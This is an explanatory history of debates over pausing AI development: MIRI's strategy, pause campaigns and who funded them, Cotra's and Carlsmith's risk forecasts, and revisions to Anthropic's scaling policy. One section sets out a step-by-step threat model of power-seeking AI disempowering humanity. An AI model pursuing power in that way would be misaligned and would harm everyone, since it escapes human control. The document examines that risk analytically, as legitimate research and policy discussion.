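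In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) wrote that MIRI's first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. MIRI chose this objective because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. ChatGPT also seemed to have changed what people, including those in government, could discuss, so useful regulation now looked more possible.

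This almost exactly reverses Yudkowsky's 2008 judgement that a technical project would be easier than a political campaign. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives much the same reasons and adds that the new hope for agreements between governments was only relative. The pessimism came before the change in public opinion, since "Death with Dignity" appeared eight months before ChatGPT, and that change gave MIRI something else to try.

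MIRI had also changed its mind about what to do with the extra time. In 2008 Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could make people much smarter before somebody built AI. Bourgon now explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance people first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. A long enough halt would allow time for this. Several readers thought such enhancement was many decades away, in which case the halt would have to last for decades too.

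The aim had become blunter by May 2024, when Gretta Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI now ranked policy, communication, and research on how governments could enforce such rules above alignment research (MIRI, 2024).

Many forum readers were delighted. One told Bourgon that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. That could be a loss if alignment is solvable in the time available. Other readers wondered whether researchers MIRI had hired for mathematics would be any good at politics, and whether an institute trying to convince governments should publish its main views on LessWrong. Bourgon's appearance on a Politico podcast reassured at least one of them.

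### The letter after six months

By late September 2023, the labs were still working on more advanced AI, and no government had imposed a moratorium. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director and an organiser of the letter, was no longer asking for a six-month pause. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, he called himself "pretty hopeful" about a summit that Britain was planning for November, which he thought was the best chance of slowing AI down.

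The letter's supporters could also point to other developments. Voters were telling pollsters that AI worried them, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. The White House had persuaded technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, though Aguirre considered these "not nearly up to the task". It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. European politicians were working on their AI law before it appeared, and ChatGPT would have alarmed many officials without the letter. The letter's clearest effect was to make it more normal for well-known people to say that AI frightened them, which probably contributed to the extinction statement two months later.

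It also annoyed people whose cooperation it needed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused its organisers of "virtue signaling" by implying that only they cared about humanity, and thought they had lost credibility with AI developers. Aguirre was looking to governments by then. He wanted China to take a leading part in the summit, and cited its system of approving chatbots before release as proof that a state can slow AI down if it wants to.

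In May, PauseAI had asked for a summit, and Britain held one at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government had its own reasons for hosting it. Its deputy prime minister spoke of taking "a step forward" towards institutions for AI safety rather than of a pause. PauseAI's members protested outside.

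## Who paid for calls to slow AI, and did funders' forecasts matter?

Most of the money behind the 2023 calls for a pause came from donations made years earlier for other purposes. The largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Groups that exist only to campaign for a pause had very little money until 2026, when Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz gave one of them about $1.5 million. Yudkowsky argues that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, relied on forecasts that made AI look distant and fairly safe. Open Philanthropy's money clearly shaped the field, but it is hard to show that its forecasts delayed calls for a pause, because people who expected dangerous AI much sooner did not call for one either.

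### Money that came before the campaign

In August 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Elon Musk had recently given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy soon gave far more. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023.

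Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016, away from MIRI and towards people connected with effective altruism, above all Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The newcomers expected AI to improve gradually and thought alignment was less difficult than MIRI did. Open Philanthropy then spread its view of the problem by paying for fellowships, conferences, academic research and training for young researchers. Campos and Schiff say pause advocacy came later, after ChatGPT, as a reaction to the industry's growing power. Their history fits the dates, but they do not try to work out what the field would have done with a different funder. Campos has a stake in the subject because he founded SaferAI, which Tallinn has funded.

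Open Philanthropy supported the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, the two organisations that led the public calls to slow AI in 2023. It gave the Future of Life Institute $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020, according to its grants database. Its largest grant to MIRI, in 2020, was about $7.7 million, part of which came from another donor. But these grants paid for research and general running costs, and neither organisation was asking for a pause at the time.

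Tallinn gave much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of "recommenders" assesses applicants, and Tallinn and a few other donors pay for the grants. The fund's published grants include $640,000 for the Future of Life Institute in 2019 and 2020, almost the same as Open Philanthropy gave, and about $979,000 for AI Impacts between 2019 and 2022. More than half of the AI Impacts money came in the second half of 2022, and in December of that year AI Impacts published Katja Grace's essay on slowing down AI. The grants were for general support, so they helped to fund AI Impacts but do not show that anybody paid for the essay.

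In 2021, Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, values at $665.8 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given the whole field by 2023. The institute may have ended up with much less, because a charity may not be able to sell such a large holding at its listed price.

It is also unclear where the money went. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* list current assets of only $1.7 million at the end of 2023 and $6.3 million a year later. Longterm Wiki reports that the institute turned part of the gift into an endowment, which may belong to a related organisation. The gift still made the institute much less dependent on other funders, so by 2023 it could organise a letter that might annoy the labs without worrying whether Open Philanthropy approved.

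### What the pause groups received

PauseAI's international organisation, PauseAI Global, became a Dutch foundation in February 2024, and its first accounting period ran until the end of 2025, according to its *Legal Information*. In a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, its leaders wrote that it had operated for three years on less than $600,000 and would run out of money that October. They wanted $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. Because they were asking for money, they had a reason to stress how little they had spent.

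Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation. In November 2024 it told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that it had only enough money to last until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024). It needed $150,000 to keep going until mid-2025, mostly for salaries. One reader gave it $90,000, the value of one bitcoin at the time. He said he was disappointed that the big funders were still overwhelmingly interested in technical safety.

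The main sums for which a donor and year are public are these:

| Recipient | Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group whose founder later joined PauseAI Global's board | 2022 | Tallinn | $44,000 |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | A private donor | $90,000 |
| MIRI, by then campaigning for a worldwide halt | 2025 | Tallinn | Up to $1,607,000, if MIRI raised money elsewhere |
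| PauseAI Global | 2026 | Tallinn | $1,017,000 |
| PauseAI Global | 2026 | Moskovitz | $480,000 |
| PauseAI's German branch | 2026 | Tallinn | $38,000 |
| PauseAI US | 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $200,000 |

The last of these comes from the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), which describes the grant as support for raising public awareness. The two grants to PauseAI Global in 2026 total about two and a half times all it had spent since 2023, but they were small for these donors. Tallinn alone expected to give $34.92 million in the fund's 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). No PauseAI group appears among that year's grants.

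### Refusals and missing grants

Funders usually publish the grants they make but not the applications they reject, so the absence of pause groups from a funder's list of grants does not show that the funder turned them away. The groups may not have applied, or the money may have reached them by another route.

The clearest refusal came from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, not Open Philanthropy. The fund had given Elmore's group, PauseAI US, several "speculation grants", which are early payments made before a main round, but gave it nothing in the main round of 2024. Elmore had expected more and had not yet heard the reasons. The fund's list does not show the early payments under the group's name, so anyone relying on the list alone would wrongly conclude that the fund had never supported it.

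Some forum readers suspected a conflict of interest because Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. One thought he let others choose the grants for that reason, but another, who seemed to know how the fund worked, said his reasons were mostly unrelated. Elmore thought the people who chose the grants might favour the industry more than they realised. That is possible but very hard to test. Tallinn also co-founded the institute that wrote the pause letter and later gave PauseAI Global more than $1 million, which counts against it.

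The evidence about Open Philanthropy is weaker. PauseAI did not exist before 2023, so Open Philanthropy could not have refused to fund it until then. PauseAI Global's tiny budget since then leaves little room for a grant of the size Open Philanthropy usually made, so any support must have been small, but the budget does not show whether the group asked for funding. Open Philanthropy did not avoid politics altogether. Campos and Schiff found that it rapidly increased its grants for AI policy and governance after ChatGPT, though such grants can support many kinds of rules short of a pause.

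The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz himself as the funder of the 2026 grant, not Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Since he also provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, the grant is good evidence that by 2026 its main funder did not object to pause campaigns on principle, but we can infer little from it about what the organisation's staff would have approved in 2023.

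### How Cotra estimated the date

Funders in this field rely mostly on their beliefs about the future. An environmental charity can measure carbon dioxide or count birds, as Campos and Schiff point out, but nobody can measure whether a grant has prevented human extinction. A funder that expects powerful AI in ten years may therefore make very different grants from one that expects it in fifty.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. By this she meant software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%. She assumed that developers could build it once they could afford enough computing power to train it, and she used biology to estimate how much they would need.

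Her method compares two quantities that change every year. One is the number of calculations needed to train the AI, which falls as researchers find better algorithms:

calculations needed = calculations needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

The other is the number of calculations a developer can afford, which is the largest training budget multiplied by the number of calculations a dollar buys. Transformative AI becomes possible in the year when the affordable number first exceeds the number needed.

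The number of calculations needed with 2020 methods is the hardest part to estimate. Cotra used six comparisons, which she called anchors. The table gives her middle estimate for each, with a date from a much simpler version of her model. In the simpler version, developers can afford 10²⁵ calculations in 2020, that number grows a hundredfold each decade, and better methods cut the number needed tenfold each decade.

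| Anchor | Calculations needed with 2020 methods | Date in the simple version |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 2030 |
| A brain-like network that gets quick feedback as it learns | 10³¹ | 2040 |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 2048 |
| A brain-like network that waits longer for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2052 |
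| A brain-like network that waits a very long time for feedback | 10³⁸ | 2063 |
| All the animal brains in the history of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2073 |

Cotra used more careful growth rates, which fall in later decades, and gave each anchor a range instead of a single number. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, giving most of the weight to the brain-like networks. Her overall median was about 2050.

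In the simple version, cutting the number needed by a factor of a thousand brings the date forward by ten years. The largest and smallest anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed Cotra's inputs to ones he found more realistic and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people chose a date first and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind about the date.

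They may both be right about their own experience. The model is useful for showing why two people disagree, because each has to write down a number for every step, but it is weak evidence for any particular year.

Cotra's date was clearly later because she assumed that the computing power needed for transformative AI would halve only every two to three and a half years. She cited a study of image-recognition programs in which the power needed for a given result halved about every 16 months. Over ten years, that faster rate cuts the power needed about 180-fold, while her rates cut it between 7-fold and 32-fold. She had reason to be cautious, since image recognition is a narrow task, but large language models soon improved much faster than most people expected.

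Cotra's forecasts were not slow by the standards of the time. In 2020 she predicted that developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040.

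### How Carlsmith reached 5%

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the disaster into six steps and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans ahead and understands how to gain power, at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
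| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

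The 5% figure accounts for a large chance that nobody builds such AI by 2070, so it is lower than his estimate of how dangerous the AI would be if it were built. If the first two steps are certain, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 10%.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Multiplying probabilities is correct, but he thinks people who split an event into many steps tend to make the total too small. They are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the answer. They also forget how much the earlier steps, if they happened, would change the odds of the later ones. If unsafe AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, that would suggest that people were bad at controlling them and had ignored many warnings, so the next step would look much more likely than it does today. A list of steps can also leave out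 other routes to the same disaster.

If the third, fourth and fifth steps each have an 80% chance and the others stay the same, the overall probability rises from 5% to 25%.

Carlsmith had tried to avoid the problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Whether he succeeded depends on whether estimates like the 40% for the fifth step were reasonable, which is a matter of judgment. His layout lets critics see which number they dispute. Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the report, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the danger was far greater than Carlsmith had estimated. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

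### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025 Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, in which he asked insiders to correct him before he repeated his criticism more widely. He believed Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had held bad views about the timing and danger of AI. He thought those views had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect its funding decisions to be based on roughly those views.

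He knew some staff had disagreed with the reports, but he didn't think tolerating dissent counted for much. He wanted to know whether people who expected AI within thirty years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, telling passengers running for the lifeboats that his experts see a 10% chance of the ship sinking within the week.

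The Oxford part of the charge did not hold up well. A commenter reported that the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, had a median forecast of 15 years in 2017, or 2032. Ord also put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% in his book *The Precipice*. Another reply described a 2017 exercise in which eight of the institute's staff made forecasts without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. These eight people may not represent all of effective altruism at Oxford, and Bostrom was not among them, but they were well known and worked at the institute that Yudkowsky's phrase most naturally suggests.

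These people did not control Open Philanthropy's money, however. Responding on that point, several people who had worked there or close to it recalled that many staff had shorter timelines than Cotra's median and put the risk above Carlsmith's 5%. They also thought that most of its AI safety grants had aimed at futures in which AI came early and was dangerous, because grants could do the most good there. The 2017 OpenAI grant fits this account, since Open Philanthropy justified it partly by the chance of transformative AI within twenty years. So does the large 2020 grant to MIRI, which came before Cotra's or Carlsmith's report was public.

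Yudkowsky was not satisfied. He suspected that a funder that privately expects AI to be far off will mostly pay for papers that support that view. He also pointed to an Open Philanthropy essay contest that awarded its prizes to critics who thought AI was further off or less dangerous than the funder did. But the contest took place in 2023, and he had asked only for evidence from before ChatGPT.

Another participant objected to treating the reports as an official line, arguing that Cotra and Carlsmith had honestly tried to work out what was true and had published their reasoning so that others could argue with it. Yudkowsky accepted that they were sincere, but replied that it is hard to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what funders and friends find respectable, and that Open Philanthropy had not treated this as a serious problem. Even an open debate can leave readers thinking that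 the sponsor's own estimate is the sensible one, especially when the sponsor pays for much of the field.

One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this confidential. They feared that others would hear that AI was important, but not that it was dangerous, and would hurry to build it. This account rests on one person's memory, and the speakers remain anonymous. If it is accurate, it weakens the charge that everybody around Open Philanthropy expected AI to be far off. But it also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about what the public heard, because people outside the room saw only the longer forecasts.

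### Did funding delay calls for a pause?

Open Philanthropy might still have bought a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 if it had believed that AI was fifteen years away and very dangerous. Short timelines were one of the main arguments for working with the labs, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to influence the companies likely to build it. The Oxford staff whose median forecasts were around 2034 did not start a pause campaign. Neither did Yudkowsky, who bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, and who thought until 2022 that a worldwide halt was too unlikely to plan for. Forecasts alone cannot explain why any of them chose other work.

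A shortage of money does not explain the delay much better. The essays that first argued openly for slowing down cost little to write, and Grace's came from an organisation that Tallinn had supported for years. PauseAI's founder started the group without a large grant. After ChatGPT's release, however, a shortage of money kept PauseAI small for three years and nearly closed its American counterpart.

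Funders may more plausibly have influenced which careers people chose, though this effect is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy spent heavily on training talented young people as alignment researchers and policy analysts and, judging by its known grants, very little on training people to organise protests or win over voters. A student who wanted a career in AI safety could see which jobs were funded. One per cent of $330 million is $3.3 million, more than five times what PauseAI Global spent in its first three years. Even so, before ChatGPT, a funder with that money to spend would first have had to find somebody who wanted to run a campaign.

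## Why did the labs go on dividing people who feared the same danger?

After 2023, people on both sides of the argument about AI labs feared that very capable AI might arrive soon, and many on both sides said they would welcome a slower pace. They disagreed about whether to trust promises that a lab can rewrite, and about whether a careful lab near the front makes the race safer or just speeds it up. In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown, and six days later some of their customers sued them over it.

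### A promise to stop later

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, three days after the Effective Altruism Forum began its debate on a pause. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

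Holden Karnofsky made the case for such policies that autumn in his essay "We're Not Ready", arguing that people who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on a conditional pause. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe will object to stopping now, because the delay has a definite downside and, in their view, no benefit. The same person can accept a rule that stops work only if a model proves dangerous, because they don't expect that to happen. Karnofsky hoped this wider agreement would lead to regulation, which would bind labs that had made no promises. Readers quoted the essay back to him in 2026, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his LessWrong post about the latest version of Anthropic's policy.

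Critics wanted to tell governments that AI progress was already too fast, and to limit the computing power companies could use for training. They objected that under a responsible scaling policy, the lab chooses which abilities count as dangerous, runs the tests, judges its own safeguards and can change the rules. One LessWrong reader argued that labs haven't committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time.

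Karnofsky had acknowledged part of this problem. In another essay he suggested that early commitments could include "escape clauses", which would release a lab if a careless competitor was close to building something more capable. But one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast when he sailed past the Sirens. He had been asking them whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI forward, and they answered that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

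The same critic thought the idea had also used resources that could have gone to a campaign for slowing down. He guessed that about 60% of the community's talent and funding went into such plans, including the work of groups that test models for dangerous abilities. Others thought this estimate was too high, since many researchers had kept studying how to make models safe. An employee of METR, one of the testing groups, added that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs.

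### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic began adjusting the policy well before it dropped the promise to pause. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

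In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its third level of security had to stop, leaving out all sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly affected that danger. This may well be correct, but Anthropic first put this level of safeguards into effect that same month, so it loosened the standard just as it had to meet it.

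The February 2026 rewrite went much further by dropping Anthropic's promise to stop alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it had imagined. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the world's most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

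The company thought its policy had partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary promises would become law, and to some extent they did, though having to publish a plan constrains developers far less than having to stop would.

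The policy of July 2026 still contains some conditional promises. They concern "highly capable" models, and they depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
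| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | It will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

The first promise resembles the safest behaviour in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the leader uses its lead to take precautions. The table includes no promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worried people most. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might consider pausing in other situations, but made no commitment.

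A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI has made progress dramatically faster, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of normal progress into one. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain, then doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools that only kept progress from slowing down would not meet this second test. AI could therefore be doing a large share of the research without meeting it.

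Reactions to the February rewrite were mostly about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. But he thought anyone inventing a new kind of policy should expect to change it drastically. One reader answered that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of this. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had argued for the changes but was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Another LessWrong reader complained that hardly anyone had mentioned that Dario Amodei, and Karnofsky by marriage, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic went public.

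One participant told the main critic that his view of these policies had "aged better than mine". The critics seem to have been right on the narrow point that a lab would not keep a promise to stop alone. Karnofsky drew a different lesson, that politicians had shown even less appetite for pausing immediately than for conditional rules. The critic said he had never expected much, and that support was about as high as he had guessed in 2023, or slightly higher. He had wanted an early pause mainly because it would make later ones easier. Seven months later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill, which supports his side only a little because announcing a bill is much easier than passing one.

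### The quarrel about candour

Responsible scaling policies also started an argument about honesty. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe of the AI company Conjecture, who had been talking to investors and politicians about a moratorium, accused safety advocates of hiding their beliefs, which the two called lying even when nobody stated a falsehood. They said that too many people in the safety community privately wished AI development would stop but thought this infeasible, so they publicly endorsed something milder to keep their influence.

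Leahy and Gabe's complaint was partly practical, because politicians told them that most of the community disagreed with them and believed there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models. They wrote that Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which promoted such policies, called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe wanted the center and Open Philanthropy to jointly announce that a sane world would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

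Forum readers voted the post down to minus five. The most popular reply compared the accused to someone who would like a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. That is honest as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Other commenters said that every successful movement compromises, and that people who work inside institutions have to choose their words.

Another reply asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the labs' safety teams believed the proposed announcement at all. If they did not, Leahy and Gabe were treating honest disagreement as dishonesty. At about the same time, Christiano wrote on the forum that a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause would reduce the danger more than responsible scaling policies could. He did not want it to be the only option, because he thought it would be costly and politically difficult. He had now said publicly what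 Leahy and Gabe accused him of hiding, but he still preferred to work on scaling policies, so neither honest disagreement nor dishonesty neatly describes his position.

The charge had more force against the people running labs. One reader recalled a May 2023 Senate hearing where a senator asked Sam Altman about his old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The senator then talked about jobs, and so did Altman. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Pressed again, Altman said only that the industry might do "significant harm to the world". The reader added that Amodei had suggested in a podcast that the chance of catastrophe was between 10% and 25%, but gave no such figure in his own Senate testimony.

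The comparison with the minimum wage works only if the campaigner has mentioned the $20 where people might notice it. Senators deciding how to regulate an industry would reasonably want to know that its leaders feared extinction. But this complaint is about a few executives and does not show that the safety community in general wanted a stop and concealed it.

### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology has scientific and public backing. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, explained in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the statement was partly meant to make people choose a side (Tegmark, 2025). He divided the community into Camp A, which wants to build superintelligence safely before somebody else does, and Camp B, which does not want anyone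 to race to build it.

People from both camps had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the new statement, but none did. He thought most politicians did not know the two camps existed and saw only people for AI and people against it. Camp B, as he described it, would regulate AI as the United States regulates medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts approve them. He wanted lawyers and experts to define the terms later, once there was political will for a ban.

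He also made an offer to lab employees who were afraid to sign first. They could write to him and promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too. Someone at one of the top companies had told him that he would have signed if not for the likely effect on his career. An OpenAI employee answered that colleagues who wanted to sign should feel free to, and that as far as he knew nobody had suffered for supporting a California AI safety bill. Others replied that no one could promise what would happen in later years.

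The same OpenAI employee did not sign, because he thought the statement was vague and expected a prohibition to drive companies and countries into secrecy, which he considered terrible for safety. People had not agreed, he thought, on what superintelligence is or on how to tell work towards it from other AI research. Another reader, who had signed in 2023, objected to making public support a condition, since smallpox vaccination and seat belts had once been unpopular. A defender of the statement said that it need not become a law, since the biologists who held back from gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar meeting of 1975 had relied on agreement and moral pressure. This answers the worry about badly written laws, but moral pressure alone would do little to stop a company that thinks it is saving the world by finishing first.

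MIRI was more specific. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners did with them. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. The researchers thought the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it straight away, but they accepted that the political will did not yet exist and that better training methods might make the treaty less effective.

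Many LessWrong readers disliked Tegmark's division into camps more than his statement. Some feared that asking people to pick a side would turn a disagreement about policy into a matter of identity, as had happened with climate change in the United States. Others said that the two groups wanted incompatible things and that politeness had hidden this for too long. One reader was annoyed that Tegmark's scheme had no place for him. He supported worldwide coordination, wanted to invest in safety in case that failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone.

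*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply on LessWrong, described two plans instead of camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. The writer argued that most people could support both, even if they worked on only one. Plan 2 also seemed to get far more money, so even someone who thought it more likely to succeed might do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1.

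The writer, an alignment researcher who was switching to Plan 1, suspected that something other than argument kept people from endorsing it. In the writer's view, some people want status and persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will be the most careful. Sincere people working on Plan 2 spend their days among them and absorb their reluctance to endorse Plan 1. A reader added other temptations, including wealth, the wish to feel in control of events, and irritation with critics.

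But that reader had also explained each part of the argument for pessimism to people who still found some parts unconvincing. These people thought current models already seemed fairly good at accepting correction, or that takeoff would probably be slow. Some believed that governments would agree to a pause only after a frightening demonstration, or that the bureaucracy needed to enforce one would do lasting harm. Someone with no interest in money or status could hold these views.

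The two plans fit together well for a researcher who studies how to detect deception in models, but badly for a company that trains the world's most capable models. As another reader pointed out, people who are hopeful about alignment may want to go faster, and every frontier lab gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Talking about plans makes the disagreement friendlier, but it doesn't settle whether someone who supports an international halt should help build a company like Anthropic in the meantime.

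### What if safety-minded people had stayed away?

In 2026 three people who supported campaigning for a pause, at least in principle, argued bitterly about who had made a pause harder to get. The argument began when someone asked Rob Bensinger, who had long worked on MIRI's communications, why he thought effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have helped with the danger from AI. On Twitter he blamed Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". Scott Alexander replied, defending the labs and their funders. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, then criticised them both.

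| | On Open Philanthropy's circle | On Anthropic | On MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | It played down its fears to look respectable and gain influence | Its leaders assume they can solve alignment until someone proves otherwise, but assume governments cannot cooperate until someone proves they can | It may share the blame for the movement's bad habits |
| Alexander | It had said openly that it was very worried | It was far better than the labs that would have led the race without it | It helped to start the race and put listeners off |
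| Shlegeris | Its AI researchers were honest, and more worried than Amodei | Amodei was sincere, but his low estimate of the danger was indefensible | Its arguments were often wrong and unpersuasive, though he generally favoured its calls for a pause |

Alexander defended the labs by imagining what would have happened if MIRI had had its way. Nobody would have founded Anthropic, he argued, and no safety-minded people would have joined labs. The race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, whose safety teams would do little more than stop chatbots from swearing. No head of a leading lab would be begging politicians to wake up. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, would not have huge amounts of computing power.

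Alexander accepted that in return AI might have arrived a couple of years later, but he thought those years would have been worthless. He argued that what matters is the time between the public recognizing the danger and the danger arriving. Suppose the public recognizes it in 2023 and dangerous AI arrives in 2030, seven years later. If progress were two years slower, the first alarming chatbot would appear in 2025 and dangerous AI in 2032, still leaving seven years.

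The arithmetic is right, but some useful work can begin before the public is involved. A researcher who began studying alignment in 2015 would have seventeen years in the slower history and fifteen in the faster one. The same goes for people designing ways to verify a treaty. How much those two years matter depends on whether such work can progress without powerful models to study, and Christiano and MIRI had disagreed about that since 2016.

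Alexander also removes only some of the people worried about AI from his imagined history. OpenAI is still racing in it, although worried people helped to found the company and build its early large models. Alexander himself blamed MIRI for getting Altman and Musk interested in AI and for introducing DeepMind to its investors. If worried people did that much to start the race, it might have been much slower had they all stayed away. Shlegeris thought the attack on MIRI was unfair, but he also doubted several of the benefits Alexander credited to the labs.

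One of those benefits was Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. Alexander thought Sutskever was truly frightened and admired him for trying to remove Altman. Another reader replied that the company had published nothing about how it planned to advance alignment, and that he knew of nobody respected for safety work who had joined it.

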